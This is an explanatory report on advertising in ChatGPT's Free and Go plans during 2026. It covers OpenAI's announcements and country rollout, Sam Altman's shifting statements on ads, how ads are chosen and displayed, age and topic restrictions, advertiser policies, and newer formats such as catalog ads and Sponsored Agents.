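# Advertising in ChatGPT's Free and Go Tiers

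## What OpenAI announced and what followed

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. A person types a question or request, and an AI model writes the reply. More than 1.2 billion people used it each week in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. It has a free plan and several paid subscriptions. ChatGPT had no ads until 2026. OpenAI announced on January 16 that it would test them and began showing them on February 9, at first only in the United States. The ads appear on two plans, the free one and a cheap subscription called Go. They are mostly placed below ChatGPT's answers and are always labeled as sponsored.

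### A plan in January, a test in February

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, announced that Go was on sale from that day for $8 a month in the United States and everywhere else ChatGPT is available. OpenAI planned to begin testing ads "in the coming weeks". The announcement showed only mock-ups of them, with a hot sauce below some Mexican recipes and holiday cottages below an answer about Santa Fe. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the plan as a major shift for a company seeking revenue before a possible stock-market listing.

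Under the plan, OpenAI would show ads only to logged-in adults in the United States, at the bottom of an answer, when an advertiser had something relevant to the conversation. It would not show ads to people who said they were under 18 or whom its software predicted to be. It would also keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

The test that began on February 9 kept those limits. OpenAI's launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), added that people on the free plan could switch ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages. It also explained that OpenAI chose ads by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. In January, OpenAI had mentioned only the current conversation as a basis for choosing ads, though its promise of a switch to turn off personalization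 implied that there would be some.

In October 2026, OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, still had an entry on why the company was "testing" ads, though by then any business in dozens of countries could buy them online.

The list of plans has stayed the same since February:

- Plans that can carry ads: Free, and Go at $8 a month in the United States.
- Plans without ads: Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu (the plan for education). Plus cost $20 a month and Pro $100 or $200 in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

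Go subscribers pay OpenAI but can still see ads. The cheapest paid plan without ads is Plus, which costs two and a half times as much as Go.

### The five principles

The January announcement also set out five principles for advertising, and OpenAI has referred back to them at each later expansion. In short form they are:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising in support of its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and to make AI more accessible.
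- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate from the answers and clearly labeled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells users' data to them.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, clear their ads data at any time and always find some way to use ChatGPT without ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

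Answer independence and conversation privacy matter most to users. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement that his biggest concern had always been whether ads would influence the chatbot's output. Both are also claims about how a system works, so evidence could in principle support or contradict them. Evidence about motives, such as wanting to make AI accessible or ranking trust above revenue, is much harder to find.

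The privacy principle promises privacy from advertisers, but not from OpenAI's own ad system, which uses the conversation to find a relevant ad.

### From one country to 89

OpenAI usually named a country weeks before ads appeared there, so most expansions have two dates, which the table lists separately. The running total counts countries where ads had started.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Running total |
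|---|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI announces a test | 0 |
| February 9 | Ads start in the United States | 1 |
| March 26 | OpenAI names Canada, Australia and New Zealand as next | 1 |
| April 16–17 | Ads start in those three countries | 4 |
| May 5 | Self-service buying opens to US advertisers | 4 |
| May 7 | OpenAI names the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as next | 4 |
| June 6 | Ads start in the United Kingdom | 5 |
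| June 22 | Ads start in Japan and South Korea | 7 |
| August 11 | OpenAI reports that all five countries named in May have launched | 7 |
| August 17 | Ads start in Mexico and Brazil | 9 |
| Late August | 31 European countries join | 40 |
| August 31 | OpenAI reports "over 40 countries"; self-service buying opens in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | about 56 |
| September 23 | Six Southeast Asian countries and Taiwan join | 63 |
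| October 21 | 26 more countries join | 89 |

According to OpenAI's release notes, ads started in Canada, Australia and New Zealand on April 16. *ChatGPT ads start in Australia today* (Gray, 2026) cites an OpenAI spokesperson who gave the date as Friday, April 17. Time zones probably account for the difference.

The August dates conflict more seriously. On August 11, OpenAI wrote that ads had "now launched" in all five of the countries it had named in May. But PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads* (2026), a trade-press report, dates the start in Mexico and Brazil to August 17, citing a post on OpenAI's LinkedIn page that day. An email to advertisers earlier in the month had also described the two countries as launching in the coming week. August 17 looks like the right date, and OpenAI seems to have announced the launch in those two countries a few days before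 it happened.

On May 5, OpenAI opened ad buying to more businesses but did not expand ads to new countries. It had at first worked directly with a small group of advertisers, and later also through advertising agencies and technology firms. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) explained that companies in the United States could now sign up by themselves through the beta version of Ads Manager, a website where a business sets a budget and uploads its own ads. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) pointed out that this mattered most to smaller businesses, which cannot afford to hand all their ad buying to big agencies.

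OpenAI took six months to expand ads from one country to nine, then about two more months to add the other eighty. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced on August 18 that ads would launch in 31 European countries the following week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* followed on September 23.

### What the country counts measure

OpenAI's totals mostly describe where advertisers can buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) uses "over 40 countries" to mean places where ads were available through the company's sales team and its partners. Nine earlier markets and 31 European ones make 40, so the figure must include at least one more country, which the post does not name.

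The count of 63 matches OpenAI's list for advertisers, *Ads Manager Availability*, as of October 1. The list includes a country if a company based and billed there can use the self-service site, so inclusion depends on the advertiser's legal address. The list can still be used to check the totals. Subtracting the nine early markets, the 31 European countries and the seven Asian countries added in September leaves 16: India and 15 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, counting Turkey and Israel. These 16 fit the regions OpenAI opened on August 31, and adding them to the early markets and the European countries gives the table's estimate of 56.

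OpenAI reports that ads expanded to 26 more countries in October, for a total of 89. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) gives the same numbers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83, which is almost certainly an error, because the same article lists 63 countries in September, and adding 26 makes 89.

Users in a country can start seeing ads before businesses there can buy them through Ads Manager. In the United Kingdom, PPC Land reported, users saw ads from June 6, but businesses could not use Ads Manager until June 22. Counting a country in the total also gives little indication of how many ads people there see. In late March, when ads ran only in the United States, roughly 85 percent of users were eligible to see them, but fewer than 20 percent saw one on any given day.

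With that caution, the October 21 list of 89 countries is the best guide to where ads run now. It includes the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the whole European Union, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also covers much of the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) names many of the newest countries: Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru, which are among 14 additions in Latin America, and Nigeria, South Africa, Serbia, Ukraine, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Pakistan in other regions.

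OpenAI's October figure of more than 100,000 advertisers counts everyone who had run a campaign since February, including any who ran one and stopped.

### The vocabulary of the business

The advertising industry has its own terms for what an advertiser buys. The examples here use an imaginary meal-kit company and an imaginary user who asks ChatGPT for dinner ideas.

- Impression: one showing of an ad to one user. The meal-kit ad appears below the answer, and that is one impression even if the user never looks at it.
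- Click: the user selects the ad and its link opens. The user taps the meal-kit ad and lands on the company's website.
- Click-through rate (CTR): clicks divided by impressions. If 1,000 impressions bring seven clicks, the rate is 0.7 percent.
- CPM (cost per mille, from the Latin for thousand): the price of 1,000 impressions. At a CPM of $25, the company pays $5,000 for 200,000 impressions.
- CPC (cost per click): the price of one click. At a CPC of $4, the company pays $200 for 50 clicks, however many impressions it took to get them.
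- Conversion: an action that the advertiser wants after someone has seen or clicked an ad. The user orders a first box of meals.
- Contextual ad: an ad chosen from the current conversation alone. The question about dinner is enough to bring up the meal kit.
- Personalized ad: an ad chosen partly from past chats, from ChatGPT's memory of the user or from earlier behavior with ads. The ad is for a vegetarian box, because the user mentioned last month that they had given up meat.
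- Annualized run rate: recent revenue multiplied up to twelve months. Ads that bring in $10 million in one month have a run rate of $120 million.

Advertisers can pay per 1,000 impressions (CPM) or per click (CPC), and the click-through rate converts one price into the other. PPC Land cites a Similarweb figure of 0.68 percent for the average click-through rate on ChatGPT ads in the United States in early May, or about 6.8 clicks per 1,000 impressions. At OpenAI's recommended starting bid of $3 to $5 a click, 1,000 impressions would cost about $20 to $34. That is close to the CPM of the time, which had reportedly fallen from around $60 at launch to as low as $25 by mid-April. CPC pricing shifts the risk that nobody clicks from the advertiser to OpenAI, which earns nothing from ads that people ignore.

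Whether ads are personalized depends on the user's country as well as their settings. A user who turns personalization off still sees ads, which then depend on the current chat and on basics such as language and general location. OpenAI did not at first offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) or Switzerland, the 31 countries that joined the rollout in late August.

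Run rates are the easiest of these figures to misread because, while sales are rising, they are higher than what the business took in over the past year. In March, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot* relayed a Reuters report that the ads had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch. That was a yearly rate, not the amount OpenAI had collected. If the calculation started from a month's sales, the ads were bringing in a little over $8 million a month. On the same assumption, the $1 billion run rate that OpenAI announced on August 31 means about $83 million a month.

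## How Sam Altman's stated view of advertising changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024 and announced it for ChatGPT in January 2026. He had dropped his general argument against ads, so the many commentators who have called this a reversal are partly right. But he never promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT, and he objected throughout to paid influence on its answers. B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported that he told US legislators as early as 2023 that OpenAI would not rule out ads, though he preferred subscriptions.

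### The "last resort" remark

In March 2024, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "kind of" hated ads "just as an aesthetic choice" and called advertising "a momentary industry", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and that they knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. He was sure that some form of ad would make sense for a chatbot, but he could also easily imagine a dystopian version in which ChatGPT answers a question by recommending a product or a vacation spot.

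Fridman then asked whether the business could last without ads. Altman thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without them. When Fridman said he didn't want to dismiss ads completely, Altman said he wasn't dismissing them either and only had "a bias against them".

The better-known remark came on May 1, 2024, at Harvard's Memorial Church, where the venture capitalist Patrick Chung interviewed Altman. StartHere's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* lists a recording of the event, which some later articles misdate to October 2024. Altman said that he hated ads, as "a personal bias". He granted that they had given the early internet a business model, but said that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. SmarterX quotes him as adding that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" to him and that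 he thought of ads as "a last resort for us".

According to TechCrunch's *Ads might be coming to ChatGPT*, Altman was answering a question about whether OpenAI might use ads to give more people access, and he made clear that he was not saying never. The link between ads and access, which became OpenAI's main justification in 2026, was therefore already there in 2024. But Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) recounts that Altman then wanted "rich" people's payments to cover free use by those who couldn't afford to pay.

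By December 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told the Financial Times that the company was weighing ads and would be "thoughtful about when and where" they appeared, as quoted by 9to5Mac. In a follow-up statement, reported in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could soon get ads*, she said OpenAI was open to other sources of revenue in the future but had "no active plans to pursue advertising".

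By then, OpenAI had hired people with advertising experience, including Shivakumar Venkataraman from Google. Friar also pointed out that Kevin Weil, then in charge of product, had worked at Instagram and knew how to introduce ads. Tech.co's *Are Ads Coming to ChatGPT?* relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI's executives were divided over advertising and that Altman was "warming up to the idea".

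### From "I hope not" to "something we'll try"

Altman's public remarks softened over the next ten months. In March 2025, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery suggested to him that serving billions of people meant advertising. Altman replied, "I hope not," and added, "I'm not opposed."

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Thompson argued that most people won't pay for software even when it plainly helps them, and that they tell a chatbot so much about what they want that even crude ads would be well targeted. Altman said he was more interested in charging a lot for an automated software engineer than in making "some number of dimes" from ads. He suggested that OpenAI might instead take a fee of about 2 percent when someone bought a product they had found with Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, but said "we're never going to take money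 to change placement or whatever".

He made the same distinction in June, in the first episode of OpenAI's podcast. He said he was "not totally against" ads and had bought things from ads on Instagram, according to The Keyword's *Sam Altman says OpenAI may explore ads in ChatGPT*. But Barchart's *Sam Altman is open to ads on ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that changing the model's output in favor of whoever paid more would be "a trust-destroying moment". He thought ads might work outside the answer, such as in a sidebar or footer. Seven months later, OpenAI announced ads at the bottom of answers.

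In October Thompson interviewed Altman again, for Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. When Thompson praised Instagram's ads, Altman said they had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck". Until then he had seen internet ads as "sort of like a tax", but Instagram had shown him things he would never have found otherwise, and he had bought a lot of them. He added that there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, though he didn't yet know what it was.

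He also told Thompson that trust in ChatGPT would "fall precipitously" if OpenAI ever gave users less than its best effort at an answer. Thompson raised a harder case, in which ten retailers sell the same product and one pays OpenAI a commission through Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. Thompson assumed ChatGPT would list that retailer first. Altman neither accepted nor rejected this, and went on to talk about Instagram.

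His fullest account of the line came on October 17, in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he used hotels as the example. If ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, that would be "probably catastrophic for your relationship with ChatGPT". If it recommended its best guess and then took the same cut that any other hotel would have paid, that was probably fine, because the fee would give OpenAI no reason to prefer one hotel to another. (With a percentage fee this isn't quite true, since a more expensive room would earn OpenAI more.)

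Cowen also asked how important ads would be. "I expect it's something we'll try at some point," Altman said, but he did not think they were OpenAI's biggest revenue opportunity. He said he had no idea what they would look like and was leaving that to his head of product, whom he called "the world expert".

### Preparations and a pause

Altman's product chief was Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications. She had previously run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where she oversaw development of its advertising product. At OpenAI, she interviewed candidates to lead a new team that would bring ads to ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026).

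Other signs of preparation appeared during 2025. The Keyword noted that news reports in April cited internal documents in which OpenAI planned for advertising income from free users in 2026. Reports late in the year described mock-ups with sponsored information in a sidebar. Around the same time, the developer Tibor Blaho found code in ChatGPT's Android app that seemed to relate to ads, though Business Insider cautioned that it might be something else.

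PPC Land also cites a September job listing for a marketing engineer and the appointment of the media agency PHD. These are weaker evidence that OpenAI planned to sell ads in its products, because both concerned ads it was buying for itself.

On December 2, Altman declared a "code red". He told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. In November, Google had released a new version of Gemini that beat OpenAI's model on industry benchmarks. PPC Land writes that OpenAI delayed ads several times in 2025, but gives a date only for this delay.

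OpenAI announced the ad test 45 days after the memo and began it ten weeks after the memo. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that the ad test fits with the decision to focus on one product, because that product has to make money at some point.

### The January posts

On January 16, 2026, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was starting to test ads. He promised that the company would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (PPC Land, 2026). His reason for the ads was that people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay" (Tom's Guide, *People want to use a lot of AI*).

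Simo made the same promise about answers in her own post that day and called it the most important of OpenAI's principles. Neither of them defended the older claim that ads set a company against its users. Ten days later, Tubefilter wrote that OpenAI still hadn't directly addressed the discrepancy between Altman's Harvard remarks and the new plan.

### Which statements the launch contradicts

Altman is accused of reversing several statements about advertising. Some expressed personal taste, some were forecasts, and one was close to a commitment.

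| Statement | Does the launch contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Altman hates ads (March and May 2024) | No. People can sell things they dislike, and he later said that he liked Instagram's ads |
| OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads (March 2024) | Not strictly, but OpenAI chose not to rely on it |
| Ads misalign a company with its users (May 2024) | Yes, unless ChatGPT's ads are an exception |
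| Paying users will fund free use (May 2024) | Partly. Advertisers now help to fund it |
| Ads are a last resort (May 2024) | Probably |
| OpenAI has no active plans for ads (Friar, December 2024) | No. It described the plans of that moment |
| OpenAI will never take money to change placement (March 2025) | No, as long as ads stay out of the answers |

The misalignment argument is the most serious of these because it is a reason to avoid ads, not just a feeling about them. It applies even to ads that appear below an answer and don't influence its text, because a company that earns money from ads has an incentive to show more of them and to keep people around to see them. Altman came to find Instagram's ads useful, but that doesn't answer the argument, since useful ads can still give a company the wrong incentives.

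OpenAI's reply came in the January announcement, where Simo wrote that by building the ad platform on its principles from the start, the company could "align our incentives with what people want from ChatGPT". That is possible in theory, but it is very different from Altman's earlier view that ads "fundamentally misalign" the incentives of users and the company.

Only three months before the announcement, Altman also told Cowen that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly", because nobody would need to buy an ad above the results if the results already gave the best answer. A similar argument could apply to ChatGPT. If its answer names the best hotel, an ad for a rival hotel underneath is useful only if the answer was wrong or incomplete. The argument is weaker when the ad is for something that goes with the answer, like the hot sauce under the recipes in OpenAI's mock-up.

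"Last resort" normally means something you do when everything else has failed. Ads were not a last resort in that sense if OpenAI was accurate in January when it described its enterprise and subscription businesses as "already strong" and ads as part of a diverse revenue model. The phrase fits better if Altman meant only that ads were the last way he would choose to pay for people who don't subscribe. He may have meant this, since the Harvard question was about widening access. Even then, OpenAI had barely tried the commissions on purchases that he had ranked above ads in March 2025, since Instant Checkout was only a few months old.

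From March 2025 onward, Altman repeatedly ruled out accepting payment to place something in ChatGPT's answers or to change them. The launch of advertising did not itself break that commitment, but whether it has held in practice depends on how the system works.

### Access or revenue

OpenAI officially justifies ads as a way to let more people use ChatGPT free or with fewer limits. In the January announcement, Simo argued that who gets to use powerful AI will determine whether it "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". A second OpenAI post, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026), added that ads help keep the product available at "free and affordable price points", which also covers Go subscribers. In February, during a public quarrel with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Altman contrasted this approach with selling "an expensive product to rich people".

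Critics think OpenAI needed the money. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) pointed to the roughly $8 billion in cash that the company burned in 2025 and took the speed of the change as a sign of financial pressure. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) also connected the change to internal projections of heavy losses. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, said at Davos that the move felt early and that perhaps OpenAI needed more revenue.

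These explanations overlap. Free use is expensive because most users don't pay, so any plan to widen it needs funding. Friar made both arguments at Davos on January 21. She said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", and that the company had to "create a strong business model" to reach everyone else.

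The December pause is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the critics' most extreme claim, that OpenAI urgently needed cash from ads. A company in that position would be unlikely to set ads aside, but losing users to Google would also have cost OpenAI money, including any future ad revenue. Altman has continued to play down the financial motive. At a BlackRock infrastructure conference after the launch, he listed ads among the things OpenAI does that look odd from outside and called them "maybe not the most profitable thing" the company could do, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. OpenAI could still need the revenue, because subscriptions might earn more per person but bring in nothing from people who will never buy one.

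## What the ads look like and who can see them

An ad in ChatGPT is normally a small box with a picture, a few words and a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI shows it only if the person and the conversation both meet certain conditions, several of which it has loosened since February.

### The parts of an ad

OpenAI's guide for advertisers lists six parts, and OpenAI adds a label to them:

- Advertiser name: the business that is paying.
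- Logo: the business's favicon, the small icon that a browser shows on a website's tab.
- Headline: a short title, usually for the product or offer.
- Description: a little more text below the headline.
- Image: a picture that the advertiser supplies.
- Landing page: the web page that opens when someone selects the ad.
- Label: the word "Sponsored", or something close to it.

The wording of the label seems to vary. Soon after the launch, MediaPost's *Marketers Starting To Identify First ChatGPT Ads* described real ads with a prominent logo and a "Sponsored" label. But *Ads inside AI* (2026), a report from the makers of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, found that ChatGPT used the label "ad" in tests in August. The tests covered only a few sessions, so they may have shown one version of several.

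OpenAI has made only minor changes to the standard ad, such as making it 40 pixels narrower, according to one Digiday report. Another, *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*, describes new buttons, such as "shop now" and "book now", and a shopping format that adds prices and customer reviews. The tall version of that format could let three or four ads appear side by side.

### From a question to a click

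OpenAI's launch post illustrates the format with a potluck, a meal to which each guest brings a dish. The steps run like this:

1. A user asks ChatGPT for help with planning a potluck.
2. ChatGPT writes some planning tips.
3. OpenAI's ad system, which runs separately from the chat model, picks an ad that suits the conversation.
4. A box from a shop called Heirloom Groceries appears below the tips. It offers an enchilada kit and gives the price and cooking time. A note adds that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that chats stay private.
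5. The user selects the box, and the shop's page opens. Its address can include a tag that tells the shop's own software that the visitor came from a ChatGPT ad.

The user can also open a menu on the ad to hide it, report it or find out why it appeared. The chat model doesn't normally have access to the ads, according to OpenAI's help page for users, so it couldn't identify the kit if the user just typed "Is that kit any good?" A fourth menu option, "Ask ChatGPT", shares the ad with the model so that it can answer questions about it.

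Real ads have followed the same pattern. According to MediaPost, Ashley Fletcher, the marketing chief of Adthena, asked ChatGPT for the best way to book a weekend away and got ads from Expedia, including one for "Romantic trips for couples". The ads came with the first answer, although some people in the industry had predicted that ads would appear only after some back-and-forth.

### Who can see an ad

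Before an ad can appear, the user and the chat have to pass six checks:

1. Plan. The user must be on the Free plan or Go. Free users who have accepted fewer messages in exchange for no ads don't see any.
2. Login. In February, users had to be logged in. OpenAI now also shows ads to people who are logged out, but only ads suitable for all ages.
3. Country. The user must be in a country where OpenAI runs ads.
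4. Age. OpenAI doesn't show ads to an account if the user has given an age under 18 or if its software predicts one.
5. Type of chat. Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user, have no ads.
6. Topic. The conversation must not be about something that OpenAI treats as sensitive or as unsuitable for advertisers.

The login rule has changed the most. In the week of the launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that the next round of testing would include logged-out users (*I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). OpenAI's help page now covers ads for logged-out users, but limits "mature-content ads" to eligible people who are logged in. The page doesn't define that term, but OpenAI's rules allow ads for R-rated films and M-rated games if the ads themselves aren't explicit.

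Passing all six checks doesn't guarantee an ad, and some people see more ads than others. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and three other researchers, who created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or about three per hundred. The ads were "clearly separated" from the answers.

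Accounts that represented lower-income users were more likely to get ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one fell by about 2 percent. If that pattern holds across the whole income range, an account with an income $50,000 higher would have a little over a third of the lower-income account's odds. The researchers couldn't explain the pattern, which might come from advertisers' choices or from differences between the simulated conversations. They found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to settle that question.

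### How OpenAI estimates age

A user can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI also uses a model to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the model combines the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the person uses it, patterns of use over time and the general topics they discuss.

None of these signals proves anyone's age. A teacher who spends the evening on homework questions could look like a student. A 16-year-old who uses ChatGPT mostly for programming could look like an adult, and so could a child who borrows a parent's account. New accounts are probably harder to judge because they have little history.

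The model can therefore mistake a teenager for an adult, in which case the teenager may see ads, or mistake an adult for a teenager, in which case the adult won't. OpenAI's help page gives no rate for either error, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 account holders say they are adults, but 50 of them are teenagers. A model that caught 80 percent of the teenagers would miss ten. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 950 adults, it would flag about 48 adults, more than the 40 teenagers it caught. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by having the model flag people on weaker evidence, but it would then flag more adults by mistake and lose potential ad revenue.

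OpenAI's promise leaves a bigger gap for logged-out use. It covers "accounts identified as belonging to users under 18", and someone who is logged out has no account to identify. A 13-year-old who opens ChatGPT without logging in could see an ad without OpenAI breaking that promise. OpenAI's safeguard in this case is to require that the ads suit all audiences.

Outside testers have found serious faults in ChatGPT's other protections for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. When testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, no alert reached the parent. These findings are a reason not to assume that OpenAI's announced safeguards work, though they aren't evidence that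 teenagers see ads.

### Which conversations are off limits

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, divides the conversations where ads are barred into two groups. One is "brand-unsafe" conversations, where advertisers wouldn't want to appear. This group includes conversations involving hate, graphic violence, sexual content, serious crime, weapons, gambling, political persuasion, wars, disasters, or heavy profanity.

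The other group protects users. OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations about:

- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend
- serious mental distress
- grief, loneliness, trouble in a relationship or the risk of losing a home
- urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship
- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT itself

The system is supposed to consider whether a barred subject is central to the conversation and whether the user has disclosed something personal. A passing mention doesn't necessarily rule out ads, and calling a conversation fictional or educational doesn't automatically allow them.

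These rules are narrower than the February ban on ads near "sensitive or regulated topics", which covered health in general. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where users ask for medical, legal or financial advice. An ad could now appear after a general question about how dental insurance works, but should not appear after a question from someone whose father was just diagnosed with cancer. The help page for users now says "personal health" where the launch post said "health".

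It is hardest to determine when to withhold ads if a person's trouble is also what makes them valuable to an advertiser. For example, OpenAI may approve American companies to advertise personal loans. Someone who asks how to borrow $2,000 quickly is a good prospect for a lender, but may also be in the kind of financial hardship that is supposed to keep ads away. The software has to detect that hardship from what the person typed.

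### Which advertisers OpenAI refuses

Separate rules cover who can advertise, wherever the ad would appear. Ordinary consumer businesses, such as shops, travel companies, local services and education providers, are generally welcome. In more sensitive fields, OpenAI refuses some ads and allows others:

| Field | Refused | Allowed or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and dating | Dating apps, sexual services, sexual health products | Swimwear and underwear in ordinary fashion ads |
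| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | Drinks above 0.5 percent alcohol, vapes, cannabis, psychedelics | CBD creams that contain no THC |
| Gambling | Betting, lotteries, poker for cash | Hotel stays at casino resorts |
| Politics and government | Campaigns, advocacy and anything from a government body | None |
| Housing and jobs | Individual listings | Websites that host listings |
| Health | Experimental treatments, high-risk procedures, unsupported claims | Approved US advertisers, such as dentists, hospitals and health insurers |
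| Finance | Credit repair, debt settlement, bullion | Approved US advertisers of products such as credit cards, mortgages and loans |
| Legal services | Services outside the United States | Licensed US professionals |

The ban on government ads extends to public service announcements, so an approved health company in the United States could run a campaign to raise awareness of a disease, but a public health department could not.

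OpenAI has revised its ad policies seven times since publishing them in March. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that the rules barred ads for legal services, but OpenAI began to permit those ads in the United States later that month. A September revision clarified that OpenAI can also reject ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position, which would presumably let it refuse ads for a rival chatbot.

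Language models and other classifiers do most of the ad reviewing. Before an ad can run, they check the advertiser, text, image and landing page, and pass some cases to people. An ad for food delivery fails if it leads to a page that sells alcohol. OpenAI also rejects any page that its systems can't read.

### Evidence on sensitive conversations

In July, SE Ranking, a company that sells software for tracking ads, tested 50,006 commercial prompts on ChatGPT in the United States and got ads on about 26 percent of them. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* gives a rate of 28.69 percent for healthcare prompts.

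This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its current rules, though it seems to conflict with the February promise. The prompts were commercial questions that SE Ranking classified as healthcare. The report doesn't include them, so outsiders can't check how personal they were. Search Engine Journal makes the same point about News & Politics, where ads appeared on 28.76 percent of prompts. Many of those prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions.

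A better test would use prompts in which the user discloses something painful, such as a bereavement or an eviction, and count the ads that follow. SE Ranking's test does show that ads are now common with commercial questions about health, which a reader of OpenAI's launch post wouldn't expect. OpenAI had updated that post three times by August without changing the sentence about regulated topics.

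OpenAI accepts that some ads will get past its checks, acknowledging in its policies that "no review system is perfect." Under those policies, the company investigates user reports and signals from its own monitoring, and in serious cases it can pause an ad while it investigates.

### Ads made from product catalogs

OpenAI has since added new ways to create ads, new destinations for people who click on them and, most recently, a new place for ads to appear.

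Retailers used to build their ChatGPT ads one product at a time. According to Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT*, they can now connect a product catalog and choose which items can appear in ads, and OpenAI's system generates the ads from the catalog's names, pictures and other details. One advertising executive told Digiday that the system can handle up to a million products per advertiser.

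The ads look the same to users and still appear below the answer with the usual label. But ads and answers now use the same product data, because retailers were already uploading these catalogs so that ChatGPT could give accurate prices and availability when people asked about shopping. Sharing a catalog doesn't let a retailer pay for a better place in the answer.

OpenAI is also introducing tools that write ads. Some can adapt an ad's wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* do not guarantee advertisers that ads made with these tools will be accurate, even though OpenAI's policies require every ad to be truthful.

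### Sponsored Agents

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on September 16, announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had described an early version that could answer questions, suggest products and collect potential customers' details.

OpenAI is testing a format with some advertisers in the United States in which clicking an ad opens another conversation, with an agent, instead of going straight to the company's website. The ad appears in the same place as before. Someone who clicked an ad for a camera could ask the agent how it performs in low light, then go on to the maker's site if they wanted to buy it.

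최 reports that OpenAI clearly marks this conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat. OpenAI's help page says that when a user messages a business through an ad, the business sees only those messages.

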